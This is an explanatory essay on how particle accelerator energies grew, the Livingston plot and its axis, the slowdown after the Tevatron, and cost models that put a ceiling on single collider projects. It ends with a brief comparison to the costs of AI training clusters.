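# Particle accelerator energies and the cost ceiling on single big-science machines

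## What are particle accelerators, and why did physicists want ever higher energies?

A particle accelerator uses electric and magnetic fields to accelerate charged particles, usually protons or electrons, to nearly the speed of light and steer them into a target or into one another. The Norwegian engineer Rolf Wideröe built the first one in Aachen in 1928, around a glass tube 88 centimetres long. Shortly before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up, more than 17,000 accelerators were running worldwide, according to *Livingston plot*, an article in the particle-physics magazine Symmetry. Thousands of those were in hospitals, and thousands more treated the surfaces of materials. Only about 140 accelerators serve fundamental research, according to *Modern and Future Colliders* (Shiltsev and Zimmermann, 2020). The biggest of these are used for particle physics, the study of what matter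 consists of at the smallest scale. The largest is the LHC, a ring 27 kilometres round at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.

### How an accelerator works

An electric field pushes anything that carries an electric charge. At CERN, the protons come from a bottle of hydrogen gas. A field strips the hydrogen atoms of their electrons, and the remaining protons pass through a chain of machines that each raise their energy. Most of the acceleration happens in radiofrequency cavities, which are metal chambers where radio waves set up an electric field that reverses direction at a fixed rhythm. CERN's *How an accelerator works* explains that the protons travel in bunches rather than a continuous stream, because they have to cross the cavity while the field points the right way. They travel inside a pipe kept under ultrahigh vacuum, since a stray gas molecule would knock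 a proton off course.

Physicists measure the energy of particles in electronvolts. One electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt. A million eV make an MeV, a thousand MeV make a GeV, and a thousand GeV make a TeV, the unit used for the largest machines. A TeV is very little energy in household terms, but it is a remarkable amount for a single proton to carry. CERN's *What is an accelerator?* compares the energy of a 6.5 TeV proton to that of a safety pin dropped from two centimetres.

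The simplest layout is a straight line of cavities, called a linear accelerator. Each particle passes through only once, so its final energy is set by the accelerating voltage per metre multiplied by the length. *Ultimate Colliders* (Shiltsev, 2023) gives the highest voltages achieved so far as about 31.5 million volts per metre in superconducting cavities and about 100 million in ordinary copper-type ones. At those rates, reaching 1 TeV takes some 30 kilometres of superconducting cavities or 10 kilometres of copper-type ones, not counting space for anything else in the tunnel.

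A ring gets round this by using the same cavities again and again. Magnets called dipoles bend the beam into a closed loop, other magnets (quadrupoles) act as lenses and keep it narrow, and on every lap the particles pass the same short accelerating section and gain a little more. The catch is that faster particles are harder to bend. In a synchrotron, the type of ring that all the large machines use, operators raise the magnetic field in step with the energy so that the orbit stays put, and when the magnets reach their strongest field the energy can go no further. For particles moving at nearly the speed of light the rule is short:

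energy in GeV ≈ 0.3 × magnetic field in tesla × bending radius in metres

The LHC's magnets reach 8.3 tesla and bend the beam on a radius of 2,800 metres, which gives a proton energy of about 7,000 GeV, or 7 TeV. Reaching a higher energy in a proton ring requires stronger magnets, a longer tunnel, or both.

### Fixed targets and colliders

Physicists use accelerated beams in two kinds of experiment. In a fixed-target experiment, the beam strikes matter at rest, such as a tank of liquid hydrogen. In a collider, two beams travelling in opposite directions meet head-on. Colliding beams is far harder because a beam is a very thin target, but it gives a higher centre-of-mass energy, which is the energy available in a collision to make new particles.

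When a fast proton hits one at rest, momentum is conserved, so the products of the collision fly forward, and the energy of that forward motion cannot go into making new particles. When two protons of equal energy collide head-on, their momenta cancel and all of their energy is available. A beam of energy E striking a particle of mass m at rest gives a collision energy of roughly √(2E × mc²), while two colliding beams of energy E give 2E. For 7,000 GeV protons, Schmickler (2020), in *Colliders*, a lecture from CERN's accelerator school, calculates a collision energy of 114.6 GeV against a fixed target and 14,000 GeV when two beams collide.

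A collider's advantage also grows with energy, because doubling the collision energy takes four times the beam energy in a fixed-target machine but only twice in a collider. According to Roy (2010), in *Why LHC?*, the Tevatron, a collider near Chicago with 1 TeV in each beam, reached the same collision energy as a fixed-target machine with a 2,000 TeV beam, which nobody could have built. Wideröe, who built the Aachen tube, filed a patent on colliding beams in 1943. The first colliders ran in the early 1960s in the Soviet Union, France and the United States, and Shiltsev counts 31 that have operated since.

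Colliders reach higher energies than fixed-target machines but produce fewer collisions. A collider's luminosity determines how many collisions it can deliver per second. The rate of any particular process is the luminosity multiplied by the cross-section, which measures how likely the process is and is expressed as an area, as though each particle were a target of that size. Luminosity rises when bunches hold more particles, cross more often or are squeezed by magnets into a smaller spot. High luminosity matters because the interesting processes are rare. According to Schmickler, protons at the LHC can collide close to a billion times a second, but only about one collision per second makes a Higgs boson, the particle for which the machine is best known.

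A hadron collider uses protons, or protons and their antimatter counterparts, antiprotons. An electron–positron collider uses electrons and positrons, the electron's antiparticles. Hadron colliders reach higher energies because their particles lose less energy to synchrotron radiation, the light that charged particles give off when something bends their path. The energy a particle loses on each lap grows with the fourth power of the ratio of its energy to its mass, while doubling the ring's radius only halves it. A proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so at equal energy in the same ring it loses about a ten-trillionth as much. At LEP, the electron–positron collider that occupied the LHC's tunnel before it, each particle lost about 3 per cent of its energy on every lap at around 100 GeV. LEP's collisions reached at most 209 GeV, while the LHC's have reached 13.6 TeV, or 13,600 GeV.

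That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of protons. A proton is made of smaller particles, quarks and the gluons that bind them, and a collision takes place between one constituent of each proton. A quark carries on average about a sixth of its proton's energy, so a proton collider has to run at roughly six times the energy of an electron–positron collider to explore the same energy range. The remaining fragments of the protons also clutter the detector. Electrons and positrons have no known parts, so operators can set the collision energy exactly, and the results are much cleaner. Roy concludes that protons suit a first survey of new energies, because they reach them more cheaply, and that electron–positron machines suit the precise follow-up.

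### Seeing finer detail

One reason physicists wanted higher energies was to see smaller details. A probe cannot show detail much smaller than its wavelength, and a particle's wavelength shrinks as its momentum grows. In the 1950s Robert Hofstadter and his colleagues at Stanford fired electrons of up to 1 GeV at protons and neutrons. At 1 GeV, an electron's wavelength is about the width of a proton, some 10⁻¹⁵ metres. The experiments showed the proton as a "soft sphere", with its charge spread through it.

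In 1967 Stanford opened a linear accelerator two miles long, which delivered electrons of up to 21 GeV. The target was liquid hydrogen at rest, so the collision energy was only about 6 GeV. The Nobel Prize's *Illustrated presentation* (1990) explains that the electron and the proton interact by exchanging a photon, a particle of light, whose wavelength sets the resolution. More energetic electrons can emit photons of shorter wavelength and so resolve finer detail. Jerome Friedman, Henry Kendall, Richard Taylor and their colleagues first measured elastic collisions, which leave the proton whole, and found nothing exciting. They then studied collisions that broke the proton up, and recorded how far each electron was deflected and how much energy it lost. Large deflections should have been very rare if the proton were soft all the way through, but they were common. The proton had to contain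 something small and hard, which physicists came to identify with the quarks that Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig had proposed in 1964. Many physicists had regarded quarks as a bookkeeping device.

Nobody had built the machine to find point-like parts. In his Nobel lecture, *Deep Inelastic Scattering*, Kendall (1990) recalls that the experiment's planners gave no thought to whether such parts might show up, and that their advance estimates of the yield from these inelastic collisions were ten to a hundred times too low. This is perhaps the best argument for going to a new energy simply to look.

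### Making heavier particles

The other reason follows from Einstein's E = mc². A collision can turn energy into new particles, but only if it has enough energy to create their mass. Physicists therefore quote masses in the same units as energies, and a proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV.

Physicists needed higher energies, for example, to produce the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak force responsible for many kinds of radioactive decay. By the late 1970s, theorists could use the way neutrinos scatter to predict masses of 60 to 80 GeV for the W and 75 to 92 GeV for the Z. No accelerator then running could produce particles that heavy (Di Lella and Rubbia, 2015, *The Discovery of the W and Z Particles*). CERN had just finished the Super Proton Synchrotron, a ring that accelerated protons to 450 GeV, but it fired them at fixed targets, which gives a collision energy of only about 29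 GeV by the square-root formula above.

In 1976 Carlo Rubbia, David Cline and Peter McIntyre proposed turning a ring of this kind into a collider, with antiprotons circulating against the protons in the same pipe. Since a quark carries about a sixth of its proton's momentum, they needed a collision energy of about six times the boson's mass, or 500 to 600 GeV. To produce even one Z a day that decayed into an electron and a positron, the collider also needed about 30 billion antiprotons daily, packed at least a hundred million times more densely than they came off the production target. Stochastic cooling, which Simon van der Meer had invented in 1972, made that density possible. The first collisions came in July 1981 at 540 GeV. The experiments had seen the W by the end of 1982 and the Z by the following spring, and Rubbia and van der Meer won the Nobel Prize in 1984.

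Raising luminosity to get more collisions at the same energy would not have taken physicists very far with proton machines, because the chance of finding a quark with a given share of its proton's energy falls steeply as that share gets larger. Shiltsev and Zimmermann give a rough rule that the heaviest particle within reach grows as the two-thirds power of the collision energy but only the one-sixth power of the total number of collisions. Doubling the mass within reach therefore takes about 2.8 times the energy with the same number of collisions, or 64 times as many collisions at the same energy.

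Bruce King, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, used a thought experiment to argue for higher energies in *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale*, a paper for a 1999 workshop. If the physicists of 1950 had been given the Tevatron and LEP, with modern detectors, he argued, they would quickly have recovered nearly all of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and forces, without any of the smaller machines that came in between. King was making a case for more colliders, and his example assumes detectors and theory that took those decades to develop. Still, it explains why the field put energy first.

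### The claim about cost

The record energy rose about tenfold per decade until the early 1990s and has risen much more slowly since. One explanation is that a single machine at the energy frontier came to cost more than its funders would pay. On this account, physics would have allowed higher energies, but growth slowed because of a cost ceiling, the largest sum that the available funders will commit to one facility. Shiltsev writes in the conclusion of *Ultimate Colliders* that for the highest-energy machines "the major limit is the cost". *On the Future High Energy Colliders* (2015) estimates that the world can afford a collider of about $10 billion or less if budgets stay about where they are and no more than a third of the money goes into building the next machine over roughly a decade.

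The same reasoning may apply to the machines that train artificial intelligence (AI) models. An AI training cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to train one model together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compares the leading clusters by computing performance, number of chips, power and hardware cost. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and developers have raised it largely by building bigger clusters, much as physicists raised collision energy by building bigger rings. These clusters are also quickly becoming more expensive, and they may reach a cost ceiling of their own.

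Both the claim that cost limits collider energies and its extension to AI are disputed. King thought in 1999 that colliders could plausibly keep up their historical pace, both technically and financially, and sketched five machines beyond the LHC that would do so by the early 2040s. Shiltsev himself lists obstacles that more money alone would not remove: electrons in a ring radiate away too much energy beyond about 1 TeV, and for a fixed supply of electric power, luminosity falls as energy rises, even though the rarer processes studied at higher energies require more of it. Governments paid for the great colliders, whereas private companies pay for most of the largest AI clusters, and a company that expects to earn its money back may keep spending past the point where a government would stop.

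## What does the Livingston plot show, and when did the growth slow?

A Livingston plot charts the energy of the leading accelerators against the year they came into use. The energy scale is logarithmic, so growth by the same factor every decade appears as a straight line. The plot is named after M. Stanley Livingston, who helped build the first cyclotron as Ernest Lawrence's student at Berkeley and published such a chart in *High-energy accelerators* (1954). *Big and Small* (2010), an article comparing accelerators with radio telescopes and computer chips, credits Enrico Fermi with presenting the curve first, also in 1954.

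Livingston found that new machines raised the record energy about tenfold every six years. Each kind of machine improved quickly, levelled off near its own limit and gave way to another, so the envelope, the line over the top of the separate curves, stayed straight. It rose by a factor of ten billion in 60 years, according to *Big and Small*. *Performance evolution and expectations management* (2012) compares this with Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips. Tenfold in six years is a doubling about every 22 months, while the speed of microprocessors doubled every 20.

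### The succession of technologies

The first machines sent particles once through a high voltage. A 1930 generator gave them about 0.1 MeV. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton reached several hundred kilovolts by charging capacitors side by side and reconnecting them in a chain, and used that voltage to split lithium nuclei. Robert Van de Graaff's generators, which carry charge to a metal sphere on a moving belt, came close to 10 MeV. Electrostatic machines could not go much further because the tubes could not withstand higher voltages (Panofsky and Breidenbach 1999, *Accelerators and detectors*).

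Lawrence and Livingston's cyclotron, which first ran in 1931, used a modest voltage many times over. A magnet bends the particles into a widening spiral, and every turn takes the same time, so an electric field that alternates at a fixed rate pushes them on each lap. The first practical cyclotron, 32 centimetres across, gave protons 1.22 MeV in January 1932, according to *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018). The method fails as particles approach the speed of light, because they gain energy but barely speed up, and so fall behind the field. Lawrence planned a 184-inch machine with enough voltage to take deuterons (nuclei of heavy hydrogen) past 100 MeV in a few turns, before they fell too far behind, but wartime work on separating isotopes intervened. Donald Kerst's betatron of 1940 accelerated electrons with a changing magnetic field. Betatrons reached about 300 MeV, where the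 electrons lost more energy to synchrotron radiation than the machine could replace.

Vladimir Veksler in 1944 and Edwin McMillan in 1945 independently discovered phase stability, which offered a better way past the cyclotron's limit. Under the right conditions, a particle that reaches the accelerating gap a little early or late gets a slightly different push, which brings it back into step. Phase stability allowed the synchrocyclotron, in which the frequency of the electric field falls as the particles gain energy. By 1950 the 184-inch machine was running on this principle and producing pions, particles about a seventh as heavy as a proton. Phase stability also allowed the synchrotron, which needs magnets only around its ring instead of across a whole disc.

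Early synchrotrons focused their beams weakly, so they needed wide beam pipes and enormous magnets. In the early 1950s physicists put their practical limit at around 10 GeV (*Collider Experiment*). In 1952 Livingston, Ernest Courant and Hartland Snyder proposed a way past this limit called strong focusing, which Nicholas Christofilos had found independently two years before. A quadrupole magnet squeezes a beam in one direction and spreads it in the other, but two of them set some distance apart, with one rotated 90 degrees, squeeze it in both. This made beams narrower, so magnets could be smaller. CERN's Proton Synchrotron used the method from 1959, and by the 1970s Fermilab, later the home of the Tevatron, had a 500 GeV ring.

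Colliding beams came next, followed by superconducting magnets. Iron magnets saturate at about 2 tesla, but superconducting coils, which carry very large currents without resistance, gave the Tevatron about 4.5 tesla. In July 1983 the Tevatron accelerated protons to a record 512 GeV, according to a Scientific American timeline. The LHC reaches 8.3 tesla with the same niobium–titanium alloy at a lower temperature. No other technology has yet replaced these magnets at the energy frontier.

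### What the vertical axis measures

Livingston plotted beam energy, a natural choice in 1954, when every accelerator fired at a target at rest. Colliders do not fit on that axis directly. Physicists therefore place each collider at the energy a single beam would need, against a proton at rest, to reach the same collision energy. Turning round the square-root formula for a fixed target gives

E_lab ≈ E_cm² / (2 m_p c²)

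Here E_lab is the equivalent beam energy, E_cm is the collision energy, and m_p c² is the energy of a proton at rest, 0.938 GeV. The LHC's design collision energy of 14 TeV (14,000 GeV) gives 14,000² / 1.876, which is about 104 million GeV, or 10¹⁷ eV. Each actual LHC beam has a design energy of 7 × 10¹² eV. Symmetry once printed the plot without explaining the axis and had to add a correction, which put the LHC at nearly 100,000 TeV.

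The plot exaggerates growth because the formula squares the collision energy. From the Tevatron at 1.8 TeV to the LHC at 14 TeV, collision energy rises 7.8-fold, but the plotted value rises 60-fold. The difference is larger over the whole history. When a slow proton hits another at rest, about half its energy is available for the collision, so the 1932 cyclotron provided about 0.6 MeV. The LHC now provides 13.6 TeV, about 22 million times as much, but its plotted value is 80 billion times the cyclotron's.

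The axis also makes the arrival of colliders look like a bigger leap than it was. The first hadron collider, the Intersecting Storage Rings (ISR) at CERN, had beams of up to 31 GeV each. The plot puts it at 2,000 GeV, four times higher than the 500 GeV ring at Fermilab, but its collision energy was only about twice as high, 62 GeV against about 31.

Several growth rates that seem to conflict agree once the plot's axis is taken into account. Tenfold growth every six years on the plot means tenfold growth every twelve years in collision energy. King, who worked in collision energy, found a factor of ten every 13 years for both hadron and electron–positron colliders, while Shiltsev and Zimmermann give a slightly faster ten years. Some versions of the plot use the energy of the colliding quarks and gluons instead. Panofsky and Breidenbach, for example, divide the energy of hadron colliders by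 6 to 10. This has little effect on the growth rate, because dividing every point by the same number moves the line down without changing its slope.

### Doubling times before and after the Tevatron

The slowdown is easiest to measure in the collision energy of hadron colliders, which have held the record since 1971. The number of doublings between two machines is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their energies, and the doubling time is the number of years between them divided by the number of doublings.

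| Collider | Date | Collision energy | Equivalent beam energy | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | February 1971 | 62 GeV | 2 TeV | |
| CERN proton–antiproton collider | July 1981 | 540 GeV | 155 TeV | 3.3 years |
| Tevatron | November 1986 | 1.8 TeV | 1,700 TeV | 3.1 years |
| LHC | March 2010 | 7 TeV | 26,000 TeV | 11.9 years |
| LHC | July 2022 | 13.6 TeV | 99,000 TeV | 12.8 years |

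Collision energy rose 29-fold between the ISR and the Tevatron, or 4.9 doublings in just under 16 years, an average of 3.2 years per doubling. It rose 7.6-fold between the Tevatron and the LHC's present energy, or 2.9 doublings in almost 36 years, so the average doubling time nearly quadrupled to 12.2 years.

Some of these dates are a matter of choice. The ISR first recorded good collisions on 17 February 1971 at 45 GeV, as Europhysics News (1971) reported, and CERN's *The Intersecting Storage Rings* gives its maximum as 62 GeV. Counting from 45 GeV shortens the doubling time up to the Tevatron to 3.0 years. The Tevatron's first collisions came on 13 October 1985 at 1.6 TeV, about three times the energy of CERN's proton–antiproton collider, according to Physics Today's *First Proton‐Antiproton Collisions at Tevatron* (1985). Fermilab's *Tevatron* dates its first collisions at 1.8 TeV to 30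 November 1986. The last row of the table covers only the LHC's rise towards its design energy, and most of that gain came in one step when the machine restarted in 2015.

The twelve-year doubling time is more sensitive to such choices than the three-year one, though none of them brings it close to three years. The Tevatron's first long run at 1.8 TeV began only in August 1992, and measuring from then to the LHC's 7 TeV in 2010 gives a doubling time of nine years. *Ultimate Colliders* lists the highest energy each machine reached beside its first year of operation, so the LHC appears with 13.6 TeV in 2009 and the Tevatron with 1.96 TeV in 1987. Those entries give a doubling time of 7.9 years, which is too short because the LHC did not reach 13.6 TeV until 2022.

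A measure that includes luminosity softens the contrast more than any of them. Palmer and Gallardo, in *High Energy Colliders*, estimate an effective "physics" energy that grows roughly as the 0.6 power of collision energy and the 0.2 power of luminosity. They put the ISR at about 0.02 TeV, the Tevatron at 0.16 and the LHC, at its design values, at 1.5. Effective energy therefore grew by a slightly larger factor from the Tevatron to the LHC than from the ISR to the Tevatron, but the later step took roughly twice as long. Their formula is meant only for very broad comparisons, and the machines reached the luminosities used in it years after they started. Still, the LHC collides far more protons than its predecessors did, which a chart of energy alone leaves out.

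### When did the line bend?

After 1986 the record rose only from 1.8 to 1.96 TeV until the LHC started up. The plot therefore has a long gap rather than a gradual flattening, and the date of the slowdown depends on when the next machine was due. At a factor of ten per decade, a 7 TeV collider should have followed the Tevatron by late 1992. At King's rate it was due in 1994. Both dates fit Shiltsev and Zimmermann's, which put the slowdown in the early 1990s. The United States cancelled the 40 TeV Superconducting Super Collider in 1993. It would have used superconducting ring magnets like the Tevatron's, so the existing technology had apparently not reached its limit when the growth stopped.

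Before the LHC was finished, physicists disagreed about whether it was on the line. Palmer and Gallardo expected it in 2005 and wrote that it would "almost exactly continue this trend", while the cancelled American machine would have come a decade too early. King thought the LHC had already fallen below the line, and that it would have needed to start in 1999 or reach 42 TeV in 2005 to stay on it.

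Palmer and Gallardo put growth at a factor of about 33 per decade on the usual axis, close to King's rate of about 35 on the same axis. Their lines sit at different heights because Palmer and Gallardo measured from the machines of 1930, while King fitted only colliders, which lie above the trend extended from the early machines. A line that starts at 10⁵ eV in 1930 and rises 33-fold per decade reaches the LHC's design energy in 2009, ten years later than King's line does.

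The LHC's first 7 TeV collisions in 2010 were thus only about five years behind the line from 1930, a delay that is hard to see on a chart covering 80 years and a dozen factors of ten. By 2022 the LHC's collision energy was 13.6 TeV, far below the roughly 145 TeV projected by the line from 1930 and the more than 900 TeV projected by King's.

Energy growth in electron–positron colliders slowed at about the same time. King's line for them passes through 100 GeV in 1989, the year the LEP collider started. By 2000, LEP's last year, the line had risen to 700 GeV but LEP had reached only 209 GeV, and no electron–positron machine has gone higher since. Builders turned to "particle factories", which run at much lower energies and very high luminosity. Shiltsev (2014), in *High-energy Particle Colliders*, counts nine colliders in operation in the early 1990s and five in the early 2010s. With so few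 machines at the frontier, one delay or cancellation can shift the trend.

Before the growth slowed, Wolfgang Panofsky, who directed the Stanford laboratory, showed an updated plot in his accelerator conference talk *From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?* (1983) and asked how long such growth could last, or whether it could last at all. *The International Linear Collider* (2007), published three years before the LHC's first collisions at 7 TeV, concluded that accelerator physics had "irrevocably fallen off" the curve.

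### The AI Impacts study

*Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) is part of a search for sudden leaps in the performance of past technologies by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence. Its data come from a Livingston chart in the slides of an accelerator course at Cornell University. The researchers converted the usual axis into three measures: particle energy, collision energy, and the Lorentz factor, which is a particle's total energy divided by its energy at rest. They modelled each measure as a single exponential trend and found that no new machine had jumped ahead of the trend by more than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

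Strong focusing and colliding beams were major inventions, yet neither produced a jump of that size in any of the three measures. New ideas therefore seem to have arrived about as fast as the old ones ran out, and builders did not push each idea to its limit in a single machine.

The study is much less informative about a slowdown, because its test counts only jumps above the trend. A single exponential also averages fast and slow periods together. A straight line from the ISR in 1971 to the LHC in 2022 gives a doubling time of 6.6 years, roughly twice the doubling time before the Tevatron and half the doubling time after it. If collision energy had kept doubling every 3.2 years after 1986, the record in 2010 would have been about 280 TeV. The LHC reached a fortieth of that, a shortfall the study's test would not detect.

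## Why does a more energetic collider cost more?

At a fixed magnetic field, a collider's bending radius has to grow in proportion to its energy. The LHC's dipoles take up about 17.6 of its 26.7 kilometres, and focusing magnets, cavities and detectors share the rest. The whole ring comes to roughly two kilometres of tunnel per TeV of collision energy, and builders have to fill all of it with magnets, vacuum pipe, cables and refrigeration. A 280 TeV collider, which the old growth rate would have produced by 2010, would need a ring about 530 kilometres round if its magnets were like the LHC's.

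In an electron ring, synchrotron radiation matters more than the strength of the magnets. LEP's particles lost about 3 GeV a lap at around 100 GeV. At 200 GeV they would have lost 16 times as much, about 48 GeV or a quarter of their energy, and the cavities would have had to replace that energy every lap. A larger ring would reduce the loss, but its tunnel would cost more.

### Luminosity and electric power

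A more energetic collider also has to deliver more collisions. The cross-sections of many interesting processes fall as the inverse square of the collision energy, so a machine with twice the energy needs about four times the luminosity to record the same number of events. *Ultimate Colliders* gives the example of W and Z bosons produced together at the LHC, with a cross-section of about 6 × 10⁻³⁹ square centimetres. At a luminosity of 2 × 10³⁴ per square centimetre per second, about the highest so far, a year with 10 million seconds of running yields about 1,200 events. A process with a quarter of that cross-section would yield 300.

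Higher luminosity usually takes more electricity. In a linear collider the beams meet only once, so the machine has to give every new bunch its full energy. The beam power is proportional to the luminosity times the beam energy, divided by how densely the particles are packed where the beams cross. Panofsky reasoned in his 1983 talk that the luminosity has to grow as the square of the beam energy, E, while the density grows in proportion to E. The beam energy and the density therefore cancel, and the power grows as E². He thought that even a single laboratory shared by the whole world could draw at most about a gigawatt, and accelerators turn no more than 10 to 30 per cent of their electricity into beam power.

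Panofsky acknowledged that this might be too pessimistic, because some odd cosmic-ray events suggested larger cross-sections at high energy. He would have gambled on that evidence only if the machine were cheap. He thought a machine expensive enough to tie up the rest of the field's budget should also be able to study things that physicists already expected to find.

Raising a collider's luminosity costs much less in construction than raising its energy. *Ultimate Colliders* puts the cost of the LHC's high-luminosity upgrade at about $1 billion, for a fivefold gain in luminosity on a machine that would cost about $10 billion at present prices.

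### Panofsky's cost laws

Panofsky sorted accelerators into two groups by how their cost grows with collision energy. In the more expensive group, cost grows as the square of the energy. Fixed-target machines belong to this group because doubling their collision energy takes four times the beam energy, and so about four times the money.

Electron–positron rings belong to the same group for a different reason. One part of their cost is proportional to the radius R, and another part, for the cavities and the power that replace the radiated energy, is proportional to E⁴/R:

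cost = A × R + B × E⁴ / R

Here A and B are constants that depend on prices. A smaller ring needs less tunnel but more cavities. The total cost is lowest when the two parts are equal, at R = E² × √(B/A), where it is 2E² × √(AB). Both the best radius and the lowest cost therefore grow as the square of the energy. Doubling LEP's energy at the lowest cost would take a ring four times as long, more than 100 kilometres around.

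Proton colliders and linear colliders make up the cheaper group, where cost is proportional to energy because the length of the machine is.

Even in the cheaper group, a machine with ten times the energy costs ten times as much unless someone finds a cheaper way to produce each unit of energy. Panofsky's chart of accelerators since the 1940s showed that each new technology had lowered the cost per unit, which allowed the record energy to rise without a matching rise in the cost of each machine. In 1983 he knew of no technology that promised to reduce that cost further.

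He illustrated the problem with the Tevatron, which was about to start operating. He estimated that a new laboratory built around a similar 1 TeV ring would have cost about $500 million, or $500 per MeV of energy in one beam and $250 per MeV of collision energy. Some physicists were then discussing a 20 TeV machine with weak, cheap magnets on cheap desert land, which one estimate put at $750 million, or about $40 per MeV.

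Panofsky was sceptical of the figure of $40 per MeV. At earlier laboratories, the site and buildings had cost about as much as the accelerator itself, and so had the first detectors and their facilities. A cheaper ring would save little unless those costs fell too. Physicists also disagreed about how to make the ring cheaper. Some wanted magnets of perhaps 10 tesla, to keep everything small, and others wanted magnets of about 2 tesla that could be mass-produced at very low cost per metre. Neither side had enough data to settle the question. If the cost stayed near $500 per MeV, a 20 TeV machine would cost $10 billion in 1983 dollars, and Panofsky thought it "dubious" that anyone could afford it.

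He concluded that the world could accommodate only a few superconducting proton colliders. After that, either a new technology would take over or the drive to higher energies would have to end. He expected a superconducting ring to go into the LEP tunnel one day, as the LHC did. He was unsure whether anyone would build a larger one, and nobody has yet.

Panofsky also gave a reason to doubt his own forecast. Near the end of the Second World War, the physicist Luis Alvarez proposed building a linear accelerator for protons from surplus military parts. He argued that the cost of a cyclotron grew as the cube of its energy, while the cost of a linear accelerator grew only in proportion to its energy, so eventually all proton accelerators would be linear. His reasoning was correct for the cyclotrons of the day, but the designers of circular machines then developed phase stability and strong focusing,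 and rings stayed ahead for decades. Any argument from cost laws assumes that no invention will change those laws, and Panofsky hoped that his own would fail in the same way.

But new inventions were getting harder to test. Builders had rarely made near-full-size prototypes that weren't also used for physics research, and Panofsky doubted that funders would commit a billion dollars based only on theory and table-top experiments. Prototypes would have to compete with the colliders for the same scarce money.

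### American and European accounting

Comparing such laws with real machines requires costs that cover the same things, and published figures often do not. European accounting covers the industrial contracts for major items such as tunnels and accelerator parts, and usually lists the laboratories' own labour separately, in person-years. The United States Department of Energy requires its laboratories to report the total project cost, which adds research and development, engineering design, management, overheads, site preparation, inflation during construction, a contingency for surprises, and sometimes the detectors.

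The American cost figure for an accelerator is typically 2 to 2.5 times the European figure for the same machine, according to Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*. The ratio came out of talks about American participation in two proposed linear colliders and in ITER, the international fusion reactor. Roser, Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Future Colliders*, list multipliers that explain most of the difference. Labour adds 36 per cent to the construction cost, management 10 per cent, research and development 7.5 per cent, inflation over about ten years of building 15 per cent, and contingency 35 per cent. Compounded, these increases multiply the cost by 2.5.

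The International Linear Collider is a proposed electron–positron machine about 34 kilometres long. In 2013 its designers estimated that it would cost $7.8 billion plus 13,000 person-years of labour. Shiltsev converts this to a total project cost of $13 billion to $19 billion.

### A formula from 17 machines

Shiltsev, a physicist at Fermilab, converted the costs of 17 large accelerators to the American basis in 2014 dollars. Seven of them existed or were under construction, and the other ten were designs with serious estimates, so more than half of his costs had never met a contractor's final bill. He gave each a range, sometimes as wide as 35 per cent either way, and divided it into civil construction, accelerator components and power infrastructure. He then compared each part with the one quantity that seemed to drive it: tunnel length L, energy E and the electric power P of the whole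 site. His formula for a greenfield facility is

cost in billions of dollars ≈ α√(L / 10 km) + β√(E / 1 TeV) + γ√(P / 100 MW)

Both α and γ are 2. The coefficient β is 1 for ordinary magnets, 2 for superconducting magnets, 8 for copper cavities and 10 for superconducting cavities. E is the collision energy for a collider and the beam energy for any other machine. Shiltsev found that the formula matches the 17 costs to within about 30 per cent, except those of four machines that had reused tunnels, injectors or other infrastructure.

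The cancelled Superconducting Super Collider was designed to reach 40 TeV, with an 87-kilometre tunnel and a site power of about 100 MW. In billions of dollars, the tunnel term is 2 × √8.7, or 5.9, the accelerator term is 2 × √40, or 12.6, and the power term is 2. The total is about $20.5 billion, most of it for the magnets and other accelerator components. The same calculation for three more colliders follows.

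| Collider | Energy | Tunnel | Site power | Formula, 2014 dollars | Shiltsev's converted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting Super Collider (design) | 40 TeV | 87 km | 100 MW | $20.5 billion | $19–25 billion |
| International Linear Collider (design) | 0.5 TeV | 34 km | 230 MW | $13.8 billion | $13–19 billion |
| LHC | 14 TeV | 27 km | 40 MW | $12.0 billion | $7–11 billion |
| RHIC, an ion collider at Brookhaven | 0.5 TeV | 3.8 km | 40 MW | $3.9 billion | $0.8–1.2 billion |

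The LHC and RHIC cost less than the formula gives, RHIC by at least a factor of three, because both were built in existing tunnels with existing injectors. The linear collider, which collides electrons and positrons at half a TeV, costs two-thirds as much as a 40 TeV proton collider because cavities cost much more than magnets.

The agreement for the American machine is weaker evidence than it seems, because Shiltsev used that machine, along with 16 others, to set the coefficients. Choosing round coefficients also involved some judgement. When he fitted a curve to each part separately, the cost of power infrastructure grew in direct proportion to power, and the coefficients for tunnels and superconducting magnets were nearer 1 than 2. Those curves give a cost of only about $12 billion for the Superconducting Super Collider, well below his own converted range.

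By 1993 the estimated cost of the American machine had reached $11.8 billion. Each of its beams was to have 20 TeV, so it would have cost $590 per MeV of beam energy. Roughly a third of that was inflation since 1983. The remaining $400 or so is much closer to Panofsky's $500 than to the $40 some physicists had hoped for.

### What could $10 billion buy?

Shiltsev estimates that the world spends about $3 billion a year on particle physics, and his ceiling of about $10 billion is a third of ten years' spending. That budget also pays for laboratory staff and research, so the ceiling applies to a collider's total project cost. A collider with a European estimate of $10 billion would have a total project cost two to two and a half times the ceiling.

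The formula can be solved for the energy that this sum buys. Suppose a greenfield proton collider needs as much tunnel per TeV as the Superconducting Super Collider, about 2.2 kilometres, and a site power of 100 MW. Then

2√(0.22 E) + 2√E + 2 = 10

where E is in TeV. The first two terms add up to about 2.93√E, so √E is about 2.7 and E is about 7 TeV. With the 30 per cent uncertainty in the formula, the answer lies anywhere between about 4 and 18 TeV. The LHC's 13.6 TeV is within that range, but it is nearly twice the central figure, and CERN did not have to pay for a new tunnel or a new chain of injectors.

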